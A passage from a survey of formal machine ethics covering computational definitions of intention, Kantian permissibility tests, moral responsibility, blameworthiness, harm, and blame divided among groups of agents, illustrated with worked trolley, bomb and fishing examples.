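Once the variables in O′ have the values that a would give them, the agent has no further reason to do a. The agent intends a particular value of O if it also considers that value possible and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. A surgeon who performs a risky operation therefore does not intend the patient to die, although the surgeon does intend to affect whether the patient lives.

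In their main example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, will have lunch with Sibella. Going to jail is worth −200 to Louis. If he wants only Rufus dead, that death is worth 100. If he wants both dead, each death is worth 50. If the bomb is certain to kill both and the risk of jail is 10 per cent, planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80 in either case. The table shows what not planting it would be worth if some deaths were going to happen anyway.

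| Deaths guaranteed without the bomb | Louis wants only Rufus dead | Louis wants both dead |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella | 0 | 50 |
| both | 100 | 100 |

In the first case, Louis would leave the bomb at home if Rufus's death were guaranteed, so he intends only that death. In the second case, guaranteeing one death wouldn't be enough, because he would still plant the bomb to kill the other person. The rough definition would therefore imply that he intends neither death. Under the formal definition he intends both, because the two deaths together are the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would make him leave the bomb at home.

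### Which alternatives to compare

According to *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), the reference set is an important difference between this definition and related ones. An earlier version by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared an action with all its alternatives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why this can fail, using the example of Daniel, a philanthropist who values every school and clinic at 1. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, and another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. After overheads of 1 each, they are worth 8 and 6, so Daniel chooses the first. If the 5 schools were guaranteed, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, so he would switch. Guaranteeing the 4 clinics would not make him switch. Comparing his choice with all the alternatives therefore implies that he intends to support only the schools. If the reference set contains only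 doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends to support both the schools and the clinics.

But that reference set is wrong for someone who can save either George or both Tom and Jim. Suppose this agent values each life at 10 and the effort of a rescue costs 1. Saving Tom and Jim would also ruin a pair of new shoes, which the agent values at 10.5. Saving George therefore has a net value of 9 and saving the other two 8.5, so the agent saves George. If the only alternative considered is doing nothing, the agent counts as intending only to save George. It counts as also intending to spare the shoes only if the reference set includes the morally better option, saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including the default action and whatever society regards as the moral choice. The programmer therefore needs a moral opinion before the machine can work out the intention,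 which is awkward if a moral principle then relies on that intention.

*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) objects that an intended outcome need not be the best possible one, since an agent may be satisfied with one that is good enough. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede that someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win the top prize and might be happy with a smaller one. The 2021 paper adds oblique intent, a legal notion that also covers almost certain side effects. This notion would be unsuitable for double effect, because the bystander would count as intending the almost certain death on the side track.

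### Hitting without killing

In a variant of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main track, and only the body of the person on it stops the trolley from reaching the five people on the main track. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use separate variables for the trolley hitting the person, the person dying and the trolley stopping, with the hit causing both the death and the stop. By their definition, whoever pulls the lever intends the hit but not the death. If the model instead has a single variable for the hit and the death, whoever pulls the lever intends the death. They accept that intention depends on the model, and suggest using the single variable for an agent who can't imagine the hit without the death.

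HERA has the same weakness. In the bridge case, a programmer who assigns the −1 to the onlooker's death instead of the collision makes the death a side effect, and the push becomes permissible. The test used by Govindarajulu and Bringsjord avoids this because it removes the onlooker altogether. Nothing then stops the trolley, so it makes no difference whether the model separates the collision from the death.

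The definition can also miss the agent's goal. A student studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job, and she values the grades and the job equally. If the grades were guaranteed, she would stop studying, because the job would follow. Under the definition, she intends the grades but not the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for her sense of accomplishment. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) starts from the goal and also counts as intended every intermediate outcome that is useful for reaching it. This supports the assumption of Berreby and colleagues that using a means implies intending it.

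### Kant on using people

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that we must never treat humanity merely as a means, but always also as an end. Berreby and colleagues express this as:

    imp(kant,A) ← causes(A,E), involves(E,people), not aim(A,E).

The doctor's only aim is to cure, so the rule forbids all three treatments under either definition of the good. The deaths alone would be enough to forbid them, but so would the patients whose condition does not change, because the program records "no impact" as an event that involves people. The rule applies to any effect on a person that is not an aim, whether or not that effect helped to achieve the aim, so it would forbid a treatment that cured 99 patients and left one unchanged.

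Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, add this check. They extend HERA's models with the goals of each action, a list of people, and a record of which actions and consequences affect each person for better or worse. An action treats a person as an end if at least one of its goals affects that person positively and none does so negatively. There are two readings of "means":

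- On the narrow reading, an action treats a person as a means if the person is affected by the action, or by something it causes, and this in turn causes one of the goals.
- On the broad reading, it is enough that the action or any of its direct consequences affects the person.

An action is permissible if everyone it uses as a means is also treated as an end. The narrow reading permits throwing the switch, because the death on the side track doesn't help save the five. The broad reading forbids it. In the other examples, the two readings agree.

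| Case | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bob kills himself to escape pain | forbidden | he no longer exists to benefit from the goal |
| Bob has a leg amputated to survive | permitted | the goal benefits him |
| Bob gives Alice flowers only so that Celia will be happy to see Alice happy | forbidden | Alice's happiness is a means but not a goal |
| Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice, intending never to repay it | forbidden | the goal harms Alice |
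| Bob lets Alice drown | permitted | he does not use her |

The principle of double effect would forbid the amputation because it is a bad means, and would permit giving the flowers because they harm nobody. The Kantian principle also permits giving the flowers if Bob makes Alice's happiness one of his goals. Lindner and Bentzen acknowledge that the Kantian principle is demanding. For example, a passenger's goals must include the taxi driver earning money, and someone who fights off a murderer must aim to keep the attacker out of jail.

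To require the rescue of Alice, they add a principle based on what Kant called wide duties, which says that the agent must choose a permitted action whose goals benefit the most people. They could not handle another of Kant's examples, in which a talented person, Bob, prefers to be lazy. Enjoying life and becoming an artist both benefit Bob, so nothing in the model makes laziness wrong.

Of the three treatments, the narrow reading would forbid only Gamma, as long as the programmer attaches the harm to the deaths and not to giving the treatment. It would permit Alpha, even though Alpha kills more people than it cures, because the principle has no condition on the total numbers killed and cured.

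Like HERA's version of double effect, this principle relies on the but-for test, which Lindner and Bentzen admit fails when someone shoots a man already dying of poison. The lifeboat case has a similar structure. If the programmer attaches the harm to the man's death, then under the but-for test the death is not a consequence of throwing him overboard, so even the broad reading permits the throw. Under the NESS test, the death would be a consequence, and the broad reading would forbid the throw.

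### Testing a purpose by universalising it

Another of Kant's formulations requires us to act only on a maxim that we can will to become a universal law. A maxim is a personal principle of the form "I will do this action for this purpose". *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (Olson, 2026) presents a logic that tests maxims, so the same action can receive different verdicts depending on its purpose. Philosophers disagree about what makes a maxim fail. Olson adopts the view that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose in a world where everyone with that purpose acted the same way.

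The reasoner first turns the maxim into a universal law by replacing the names in it with variables. "Karli makes a false promise to Jan to get money for travel" becomes "everyone who wants money for travel makes a false promise to someone". The reasoner then assumes that Karli wills both this law and her own maxim, and checks for a contradiction. Willing a maxim implies believing that the action is a cause of the purpose, and willing anything requires being alive.

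Olson proves that three maxims are impermissible:

- **Making a false promise to get money.** A promise brings in money only if someone believes it, and nobody believes promises in a world of false ones. Karli therefore wills both that her promise works and that it doesn't.
- **Murdering a rival to get a secure job.** Someone else wants to be hired over Karli. Under the universal law that person murders her, so the murder no longer gets her a secure job.
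- **Never helping others, to have more leisure.** Everyone wants leisure, so nobody would help anyone. Nobody can stay alive without some help, so Karli wills a world in which she is not alive to will anything.

The contradictions about promising and murder concern the maxim's own purpose, so they yield strict duties never to act that way for that purpose. The contradiction about helping yields only a duty to help someone at some time, because it concerns a condition for willing anything. A surgeon who cuts into a consenting patient to save her life passes the test, because the operation would still work if every surgeon did the same. A rule against causing harm would need an exception for such operations.

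The proof about promising is flawed because it assumes, as a background fact, that people believe promises only if nobody makes a false one. Karli's own false promise therefore produces the contradiction without the universal law. If anyone else had ever made a false promise, an honest promise to repay would fail too. Olson notes that real promising survives occasional breaches, and plans to add quantifiers such as "most" and "few". The proofs about murder and helping do depend on the universal law.

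Singh's *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022) had already added the universal law formula as an axiom to a deontic logic in Isabelle, a proof assistant that can find proofs automatically. Olson writes the proofs out, but goes further in representing why a universalised action stops working and in separating the two kinds of duty.

Olson's logic also takes the wording of the maxim as given. If the input describes Karli's murder of Jan as "destroys a collection of cells", the description is true, but the logic may permit the maxim. Philosophers have argued that choosing the right description takes moral judgement, and Olson accepts that the logic reduces the need for human moral intuition but may not remove it.

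## From causing an outcome to being responsible for it

A train driver who hits a car that has crossed the railway illegally is a cause of the motorist's death but is not responsible for it. A hotel guest who switches on a light is not responsible for the short circuit that follows either. Beckers uses these examples to show that responsibility takes more than causation, since neither person could have known what their action would lead to. In the general schema that Beckers sets out, an agent that performs an action is responsible for an outcome if:

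- the agent had control over the action (the control condition);
- the action caused the outcome (the causal condition);
- the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else (the epistemic condition).

The epistemic condition is circular because it mentions responsibility. To avoid this, a theory has to specify what the agent must have believed about its alternatives. It could require the agent to have believed that another action would have prevented the outcome, or only that another action would not have caused it.

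In philosophy, the control condition raises the question of free will. Beckers avoids it by treating any action that results from the correct operation of a program as under that program's control. On this view, a robot controls a turn that its planner selects, but not a jerk of its arm during a power surge. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, require more: an autonomous choice by an agent that can reflect on its beliefs and desires, a causal contribution, and a reasonable opportunity to do otherwise. A program like HERA has control in Beckers's sense, but it cannot reflect in this way.

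### Responsibility, blame and liability

Beckers holds that an agent must be responsible for an outcome to deserve blame or praise for it. Blame also depends on whether the outcome was bad, whether it was worse than what would have happened otherwise, and what the agent would have had to give up to act differently. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) lists other factors that may matter, describing a framework of nine that includes the agent's role, desires and character.

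*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tests how language models judge responsibility and blame, using separate tasks for each. It draws on the psychologist Bernard Weiner's model, in which an observer first decides whether a person or the situation caused the outcome, then whether the person could control it, and then whether there were mitigating circumstances. Such circumstances can reduce blame even when the person is still responsible.

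Legal liability is different again, because the law can assign it to someone who neither performed the action nor foresaw the outcome. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) notes that the UK's law commissions recommended that manufacturers of self-driving cars, not drivers, be legally responsible for crashes. People also distinguish blame from payment. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, cites earlier research in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm caused by machines but expected developers to pay more. Research on whether people blame machines less than humans has given mixed results. In one experiment, people blamed the automated member of a driving team less than the human when both made a mistake, while in another they blamed automated drivers more.

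### A degree of blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner measure blame on a scale from 0 to 1. Let a be the agent's action, a′ an alternative and φ the outcome. The measure starts from how much more likely a made the outcome than a′ would have:

    δ(a, a′, φ) = max(0, Pr(φ | a) − Pr(φ | a′))

It then reduces this difference if the alternative would have cost the agent more:

    db(a, a′, φ) = δ(a, a′, φ) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

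Here c is the cost of an action, which can include effort, danger or distress. N is larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N makes cost matter less. The agent's degree of blameworthiness for φ is the highest value of db over all the alternatives.

In the main example, six people will die if an agent does nothing. If the agent pulls a lever, five of them still die, but the sixth dies with a probability of only 0.2. An agent that does nothing has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 − 1 = 0 for the five deaths, since pulling the lever would not have prevented them. For the sixth death, the degree is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 before costs are considered. If pulling the lever costs 10 more than doing nothing, the degree falls to 0.8 × 30/40 = 0.6 when N is 40, but only to 0.79 when N is 1,000. An agent is therefore to blame for an outcome only if another action would have made that outcome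 less likely, even if a better action was available overall. Similarly, a prosecutor chooses charges according to the outcomes for which the defendant is to blame.

The discount for cost handles cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. If Bob does nothing, δ is 1, but his degree of blameworthiness is close to 0 if N is only slightly larger than the cost of his life, and 0.9 if N is ten times that cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the choice of N is somewhat subjective. Braham and van Hees can excuse Bob without a discount, by saying that he had no reasonable opportunity to do otherwise and so is not responsible at all.

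The measure applies to one outcome at a time and does not determine what the agent should do. In the trolley problem, if costs are ignored, a bystander who throws the switch is blameworthy to degree 1 for the one death, and one who refrains is blameworthy to degree 1 for the five deaths. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness, causation and intention as part of judging moral responsibility but give no formula for combining them.

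### What the agent should have known

The result also depends on whose probabilities we use. Someone who drives after several beers may honestly think an accident unlikely. A doctor may honestly believe that a drug is safe for a patient with a heart condition because the doctor was too lazy to read the literature that warned against it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do not want these beliefs to excuse anyone. For the doctor, they would use the probabilities that someone who had read the literature would assign. The formula works with any probabilities, so someone has to decide what the agent ought to have known. A machine that used only its own beliefs could keep its blame low by never looking for warnings.

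Kirfel, Bunk and colleagues (2023), in *Father, don't forgive them, for they could have known what they're doing*, tested how people judge those who cause harm without knowing it. In their first experiment, 201 people read about chief executives who approved products that turned out to harm the environment. Some executives did not know about the harm because a report did not mention the relevant study. Others knew the study existed but chose not to look at it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the fitted model implies average responsibility ratings of about 6.2 for unintentional ignorance, 7.9 for wilful ignorance and 9.4 for knowledge.

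In the second experiment, 395 people read versions in which the ignorant executive thought the chance of harm was either 20 or 50 per cent. If cancelling the product would have avoided the harm, the executive's degree of blameworthiness, based on their own beliefs and ignoring costs, is 0.2 or 0.5. Participants' ratings did not differ reliably between the two versions. They still held wilfully ignorant executives more responsible than those whose ignorance was not wilful, and thought them more likely to have launched the product even with full knowledge. The gap between the two kinds of ignorance shrank further in a third experiment, which stated whether knowledge would have changed the decision.

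Each participant saw only one of the two percentages, which makes a difference harder to detect, and the question was about responsibility rather than blame. The results still support Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's decision not to rely on the agent's own beliefs. They also suggest that people consider what the agent would have done with better information, which the formula leaves out.

Philosophers disagree about whether a blameworthy agent must know that its conduct is wrong all things considered, or need only believe that it has the features that make it wrong, or merely be capable of noticing them (*Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The formal definitions require only beliefs about outcomes and their causes, so a program can satisfy them without any concept of wrongness.

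### Why praise needs its own definition

If Bob does nothing and Tom lives, Bob's degree of "blameworthiness" for Tom's survival is 1, because Bob could have shot him, but Bob deserves no praise for this. To judge praise, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore compare an action only with a default, usually doing nothing, and they give no praise for outcomes that the agent did not intend. A greater burden on the agent now increases praise, since we admire a rescuer more if the rescue was dangerous. But an agent that chose a needlessly burdensome method receives only as much extra credit as the least burdensome equally effective action would have earned.

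They intended praise to stay between 0 and 1, but the formula they print can take it above 1. The formula adds (1 − δ) × (M + extra cost)/M to δ, where M plays a similar role to N. Any extra cost therefore takes the total above 1 unless δ is 1. Replacing the fraction with (extra cost)/M would fix this, provided M is larger than any extra cost.

### Causing an outcome or making it likelier

If we use δ as an epistemic condition, an agent is responsible only if it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. Braham and van Hees instead consider how likely the agent's own action was to cause the outcome. In Beckers's version of their condition, an agent is responsible only if it believed that some alternative was less likely to be a NESS cause of the outcome. The two conditions usually agree, because an action cannot cause an outcome that does not occur.

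Braham and van Hees use game theory and assume that the agents know the outcome of every combination of actions and are unsure only about what the others will do. Whoever sets up the game decides whose responsibility is in question. Suppose someone promises to water a neighbour's plant but does not, and the plant dies. A test that counts this omission as a cause may also count the Queen of England's failure to water it. Braham and van Hees avoid this problem by leaving the Queen out of the game.

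Beckers constructed a case in which the two epistemic conditions conflict. A bomb has three detonators and two switches. Detonator 1 works if only switch 1 is on, detonator 2 works if only switch 2 is on, and detonator 3 works whenever switch 1 is on. The second assassin controls switch 2 and believes there is a 0.6 chance that the first assassin will turn on switch 1.

| Second assassin's choice | Switch 1 on (0.6) | Switch 1 off (0.4) | Chance of explosion | Chance of causing it |
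|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn switch 2 on | detonator 3 works; the choice is not a cause | detonator 2 works; the choice is a cause | 1 | 0.4 |
| Leave switch 2 off | detonators 1 and 3 work; the choice is a cause | no explosion | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second assassin turns switch 2 on, the first assassin leaves switch 1 off, and the bomb explodes. The second assassin clearly seems responsible, because turning the switch on raised the chance of an explosion from 0.6 to 1. But it also reduced the second assassin's chance of causing the explosion from 0.6 to 0.4, so the second assassin is not responsible under Braham and van Hees's condition. Beckers concludes that the chance of the outcome matters more than the chance of causing it.

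The example relies on counting "leaving the switch off" as a cause. In the action language of Sarmiento and colleagues, an omission is not an event, so the second assassin cannot cause the explosion by doing nothing. The chance of causing it is then 0.4 for turning the switch on and 0 for leaving it off, and the second assassin is responsible under both conditions. The conflict returns if the switch starts in a neutral position and has to be turned one way or the other, because both choices are then actions.

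A firing squad poses a problem for the other condition. Each of ten trained soldiers is certain that the rest will shoot, so each believes that the prisoner will die whether or not he shoots. No soldier's shot makes the death more likely, so if responsibility requires making the outcome more likely, nobody is responsible, which Beckers finds unacceptable.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept the same consequence for blame in a similar case, in which Jones votes for Smith but the army will install Smith as the winner anyway. If the army is certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the result is 0. They add that nobody can be certain of this, and that any doubt makes the degree positive. The degree is still small when the doubt is small. For example, a soldier who believes there is one chance in a thousand that the prisoner would survive without his shot has a degree of 0.001.

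### Beckers's combined definition

Beckers combines the two conditions. An agent that performs a is responsible for outcome o if a is a CNESS cause of o and the agent believed that some alternative a′ met one of these conditions:

- o was less likely under a′ than under a;
- o was equally likely under both, but a′ was less likely than a to be a CNESS cause of o.

The second assassin meets the first of these conditions and the soldiers meet the second, so they are all responsible. The definition uses the agent's own probabilities, so it would excuse the doctor who did not read the warning. To avoid this, we would have to substitute the probabilities the doctor should have had.

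If we apply the definition to HERA's model of the lifeboat, the crew is responsible for the death of the man they throw overboard, although he would have died anyway. Throwing him out is a CNESS cause of his death, but letting the boat sink is not, because throwing him out would have killed him by a shorter path through the same variables. The crew's degree of blameworthiness for his death is 0. It makes sense for them to be responsible but not blameworthy if responsibility is weaker than blame, since they have to answer for killing him but can point to the three people they saved.

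Responsibility under this definition also depends on luck. If the first assassin had turned on switch 1, detonator 3 would have set off the bomb, and the second assassin would not have been responsible despite making the same choice with the same beliefs. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness does not depend on what actually happened, so it is 0.4 in both cases, before costs.

Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is 0 for an agent that is not responsible. Otherwise, we take the actions that make the outcome least likely and choose from them the one least likely to cause it. If we call this action a″, the degree is

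    d = [Pr(o | a) − Pr(o | a″)] + α × max(0, Pr(a causes o) − Pr(a″ causes o))

α sets the weight given to the chance of causing the outcome. In the bombing case, the first term is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The second is 0, because turning the switch on was less likely to cause the explosion than leaving it off. Each soldier in the firing squad has a degree of responsibility of 0 + α × 1 = α, so the soldiers' responsibility depends entirely on the choice of α. The degree can exceed 1, since a lone gunman who is certain to kill has a degree of 1 + α.

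The measure matches some experimental findings. Suppose two assassins both shoot a victim, and either shot would be enough to kill. One assassin shoots 95 per cent of the time and the other only 5 per cent. The reliable assassin expected the victim to survive without his shot, so his degree is 0.95 + α. The hesitant one expected the victim to die anyway, so his is 0.05 + α. If both shots are needed, the order reverses, because only the hesitant assassin could expect the other to shoot. In an experiment by Kirfel and Lagnado (2021), people's judgements followed this pattern. They held the agent whose action was typical more responsible when either action was enough, and the agent whose action was atypical more responsible when both were necessary.

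### Using the measure to decide

An agent that is still choosing does not know what its action will cause, so it can use only the parts of these definitions that concern its expectations. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore expect autonomous agents to focus on blameworthiness. Blameworthiness is also relatively easy to compute, because the time needed grows polynomially with the number of possible situations and actions, whereas checking whether an action was part of a cause can quickly become intractable in large models. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023) adapts the formula to games, such as one with a robot that might break an item by moving quickly, and suggests that this version may suit a system designer or an arbiter.

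Beckers's definition can also serve as a decision rule. The agent chooses the action that minimizes the probability of a bad outcome and breaks ties by minimizing the probability that its action causes that outcome. No alternative then satisfies the epistemic condition, so the agent cannot be responsible for the outcome. A soldier who followed this rule would refuse to shoot, even though the prisoner would still die.

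The rule covers only one outcome. In the trolley problem, the agent minimises the chance of one death by refraining and the chance of five deaths by throwing the switch, so it needs a way to compare the two outcomes. Beckers suggests that an AI system should try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, which requires a definition of harm.

### When an action harms someone

Beckers and colleagues define harm by comparing the outcome with a default utility d, the level of well-being that we take as normal in the situation. An event harms a person if:

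- the outcome's utility for that person is below d (H1);
- the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one (H2).

The harm is strict if, in addition, the same alternative would not in fact have led to something worse (H3). This account uses the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of causation, which allows some facts to be held fixed.

The default distinguishes harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he could have been, but nobody would say that Batman harmed him. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so having none is the default and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default would be higher and Batman would have harmed him. By the same reasoning, a diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where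 waiters expect tips, but not in a country where they don't.

In their main example, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. The driver, Bob, would need up to ten seconds to take over, so the system steers into the safety fence without alerting him. The crash injures Bob, but less severely than hitting the stationary car would have. Let Bob's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car, with a default utility of 1.

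If the system's only other option was to do nothing, steering into the fence harmed Bob. The outcome is worse than the default, and if we remove the swerve while holding fixed that his car did not hit the stationary one, he is unhurt. But the system did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would in fact have led to the worse crash. Bob believes that he could have avoided both collisions if the system had alerted him. If we include alerting him as an option and he is right, the system strictly harmed him. The two sides disagree about which options to include, and the definition does not settle that.

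What a machine may do depends on which kind of harm its rule forbids. If a car can only swerve or do nothing, a rule against causing harm permits neither option, but a rule against causing strict harm requires it to swerve.

In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object that this account is too permissive, because being an actual cause of a bad outcome is necessary for harm but not sufficient. They criticise the freedom to choose which facts to hold fixed. In Bob's case, the finding of plain harm depends on imagining that his car hits neither the fence nor the stationary car, although none of the system's options leads to this. They regard strict harm as much closer to their own definition, which compares an action with a default action.

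Beckers and colleagues reply with an example in which a doctor prescribes a drug and the patient has a rare and severe allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow clinical guidelines and the doctor did so, the drug did not harm the patient under Richens and colleagues' definition. But the drug clearly harmed the patient, even though we would not blame the doctor.

### Measuring harm

Beckers and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, extend the definition to amounts. Relative to an alternative outcome o′ that meets the causal condition, the harm of the actual outcome o is

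    max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o))

and the total is the largest such value. Suppose a 20 per cent tip is the default, with a utility of 0.2, but a diner with a 100-dollar bill has only 5 dollars in cash and no way to get more. Leaving 1 dollar does a harm of 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, because the waiter could not have received more than 5. Leaving all 5 does no harm.

An agent can then choose the action with the lowest expected harm, which is not always the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose a drug keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, while an operation cures the patient with probability 0.9 and otherwise kills them. The operation has the higher expected utility, 0.9. If the default is full health, it also has the lower expected harm, 0.1 against 0.5. But if the patient has become used to life on the drug, a reasonable default is 0.5. The drug then does no harm and the operation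 has an expected harm of 0.05, so the agent should prescribe the drug.

The dispute with Richens and colleagues also affects the numbers. In one example, half the patients with a disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both treatments have an 80 per cent survival rate, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

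| | Patients harmed, with no treatment as the default action | Patients harmed, with a cure as the default outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 20% |
| No treatment | 0% | 46% |

The first column follows Richens and colleagues, who count only the patients who would have recovered untreated. In the second column, Treatment 1 harms the patients who die under it but whom Treatment 2 would have cured, a proportion of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 if the effects are independent. The 46 per cent figure comes from applying the same reasoning to patients who receive neither treatment.

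Beckers and colleagues object that under the first approach, an agent that minimised harm would rather leave everyone untreated than use Treatment 2. But the agent that Richens and colleagues describe maximises expected utility minus λ times the harm, where λ is a number expressing aversion to harm. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, Treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ and no treatment scores 0.5, so this agent would withhold Treatment 2 only if λ were above 3.

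Judgments of harm can also depend too much on the choice of default. Suppose a hospital could save five patients by killing a healthy passer-by, Billy, for his organs. Beckers and colleagues take everyone's current state of health as the default and conclude that killing Billy harms him, while sparing him harms nobody. But the five patients are alive now and will die without the organs, which would put them below that default. Since the definition allows omissions as causes, sparing Billy harms them too, unless their default is the death they already face.

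Expected harm can also conflict with what people want. Beckers and colleagues imagine that driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of death per trip, and that driving 20 per cent slower halves it. They give a safe, fast trip a utility of 1, a safe, slow one 0.9 and a fatal one −1,000,000. With a default of 1, the expected harm is about 1 at the speed limit and 0.6 at the lower speed, yet most people drive at the limit. To match this behaviour, they apply a weighting function that treats the tiny probabilities as 0. People also sometimes overweight small risks. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, which increased the number of deaths. An agent whose weighting function matches human behaviour would reproduce these mistakes along with the preferences.

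An expanded version of *Quantifying Harm*, which appeared after Halpern's death in February 2026, extends the criticism of Richens and colleagues to precision medicine, where some researchers also treat "no treatment" as the default. It cites experiments in which people chose differently between identical gambles depending on whether the context offered high or low rewards. Either a shift in the default or a change in the utilities would explain this. Beckers and colleagues call for experiments that could distinguish the two and research into what determines the default.

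## Responsibility shared among several agents

A hundred fishermen live by a lake, and all the fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish this year. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish whatever he does, so he overfishes too, and the fish die out. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, use this case to show that the degree of blameworthiness defined for a single agent fails in groups. It depends on how much more likely the agent's action made the outcome. One fisherman's restraint would barely have improved the fish's chances, so each fisherman's degree of blameworthiness is close to 0. Substituting the beliefs they should have had doesn't fix this, because their beliefs about what the others would do were correct.

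Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already described a version of the problem. The fishermen together could have saved the fish, so the group's degree of blame is close to 1 if we treat it as one agent. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggested that an older measure might help to divide this blame among the members, but left the details open.

### How close an agent was to being decisive

The older measure comes from *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004). Let k be the smallest number of changes to the actual situation that would make the outcome depend on the agent's action. The agent's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1) if the action was a cause of the outcome, and 0 otherwise.

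Suppose eleven people vote and a candidate wins 6–5. If any of the six supporters had voted the other way, the candidate would have lost, so k is 0 and each supporter has a degree of responsibility of 1. People who voted for the loser have a degree of 0. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1,001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501.

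If all hundred fishermen overfish, 90 of the others would have to stop before any one man's choice was decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/91. This degree is small, but it doesn't depend on what the fisherman believed. The degrees add up to 6 in the 6–5 vote and to 11/6 in the 11–0 vote, so they are not shares of a fixed total.

Chockler and Halpern account for beliefs with a separate "degree of blame", the degree of responsibility that an agent should expect before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet and nobody knows which. The man with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is also 1/10, ignoring costs. If all ten rifles are loaded, each man's degree of blame is still 1/10, because the nine others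 would have to hold their fire before his shot was decisive, but his degree of blameworthiness is 0.

An agent's degree of responsibility can depend on which changes the model allows. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) considers voters who control blocks of votes. Suppose one voter has eight votes and another has three, and both support the winner. If the first voter must cast all eight together, the second can never affect the outcome, so the second voter's degree of responsibility is 0. If the first voter may split the block 4–4, that one change makes the second voter decisive and raises the second voter's degree to 1/2.

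### Blaming the group, then dividing the blame

Friedenberg and Halpern start with the group. They compare the chance of the bad outcome as things stood with its chance if the members had coordinated, and reduce the difference according to the cost of coordinating:

    gb = max(0, Pr(φ as things stood) − Pr(φ with coordination)) × (N − extra cost) / N

Here φ is the outcome and N sets how much cost matters, as in the measure for individuals. The group's degree is the highest value over all the ways it could have coordinated. That degree is close to 0 if no two fishermen share a language, because coordination is then very costly, and close to 1 if they could easily have fined anyone who overfished.

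They use the Shapley value from game theory to divide the group's degree of blameworthiness among its members. A member's share is the amount it adds to the group's blameworthiness when it joins, averaged over every order in which the members could join one at a time. This is the only division that meets three conditions: the shares add up to the group's degree, renaming the agents doesn't change their shares, and an agent that adds more to every group never gets a smaller share. If coordination would have been free and certain to work, each fisherman's share is 1/100.

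In a longer example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a bill that everyone thinks should pass. Five members vote no and the bill fails. One of the five had believed that each of the other six had a 60 per cent chance of voting yes. She also believed that n members could use social pressure to raise everyone's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points, at a cost of 100n, and that switching her own vote would cost 2,000.

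If all seven had applied pressure, each of the other six would have voted yes with probability 0.95, and the chance of failure would have fallen by 0.453, at a cost of 700. The published figures fit N = 5,000, which gives the group a degree of 0.453 × 4,300/5,000 = 0.390. Her own share is 0.073. If switching her vote had cost only 500, the group's degree would be the same, but her share would rise to 0.120. If she had thought pressure less effective (3n points), the group's degree would fall to 0.317, but her share would rise to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more.

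All these figures depend on one member's beliefs. A group has no beliefs of its own, so someone has to choose whose beliefs to use. If members each calculate their share from their own beliefs, the shares may not add up to any group's total. Some philosophers also reject the first condition. Cooper argued in 1968 that collective responsibility isn't always divisible, just as no single ingredient accounts for a measurable part of a stew's flavour.

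### Gaps and diffusion

Responsibility can also be defined without probabilities, by what each agent could have guaranteed. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, call an agent counterfactually responsible for a bad outcome if it had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This is a strict reading of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's formula that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise.

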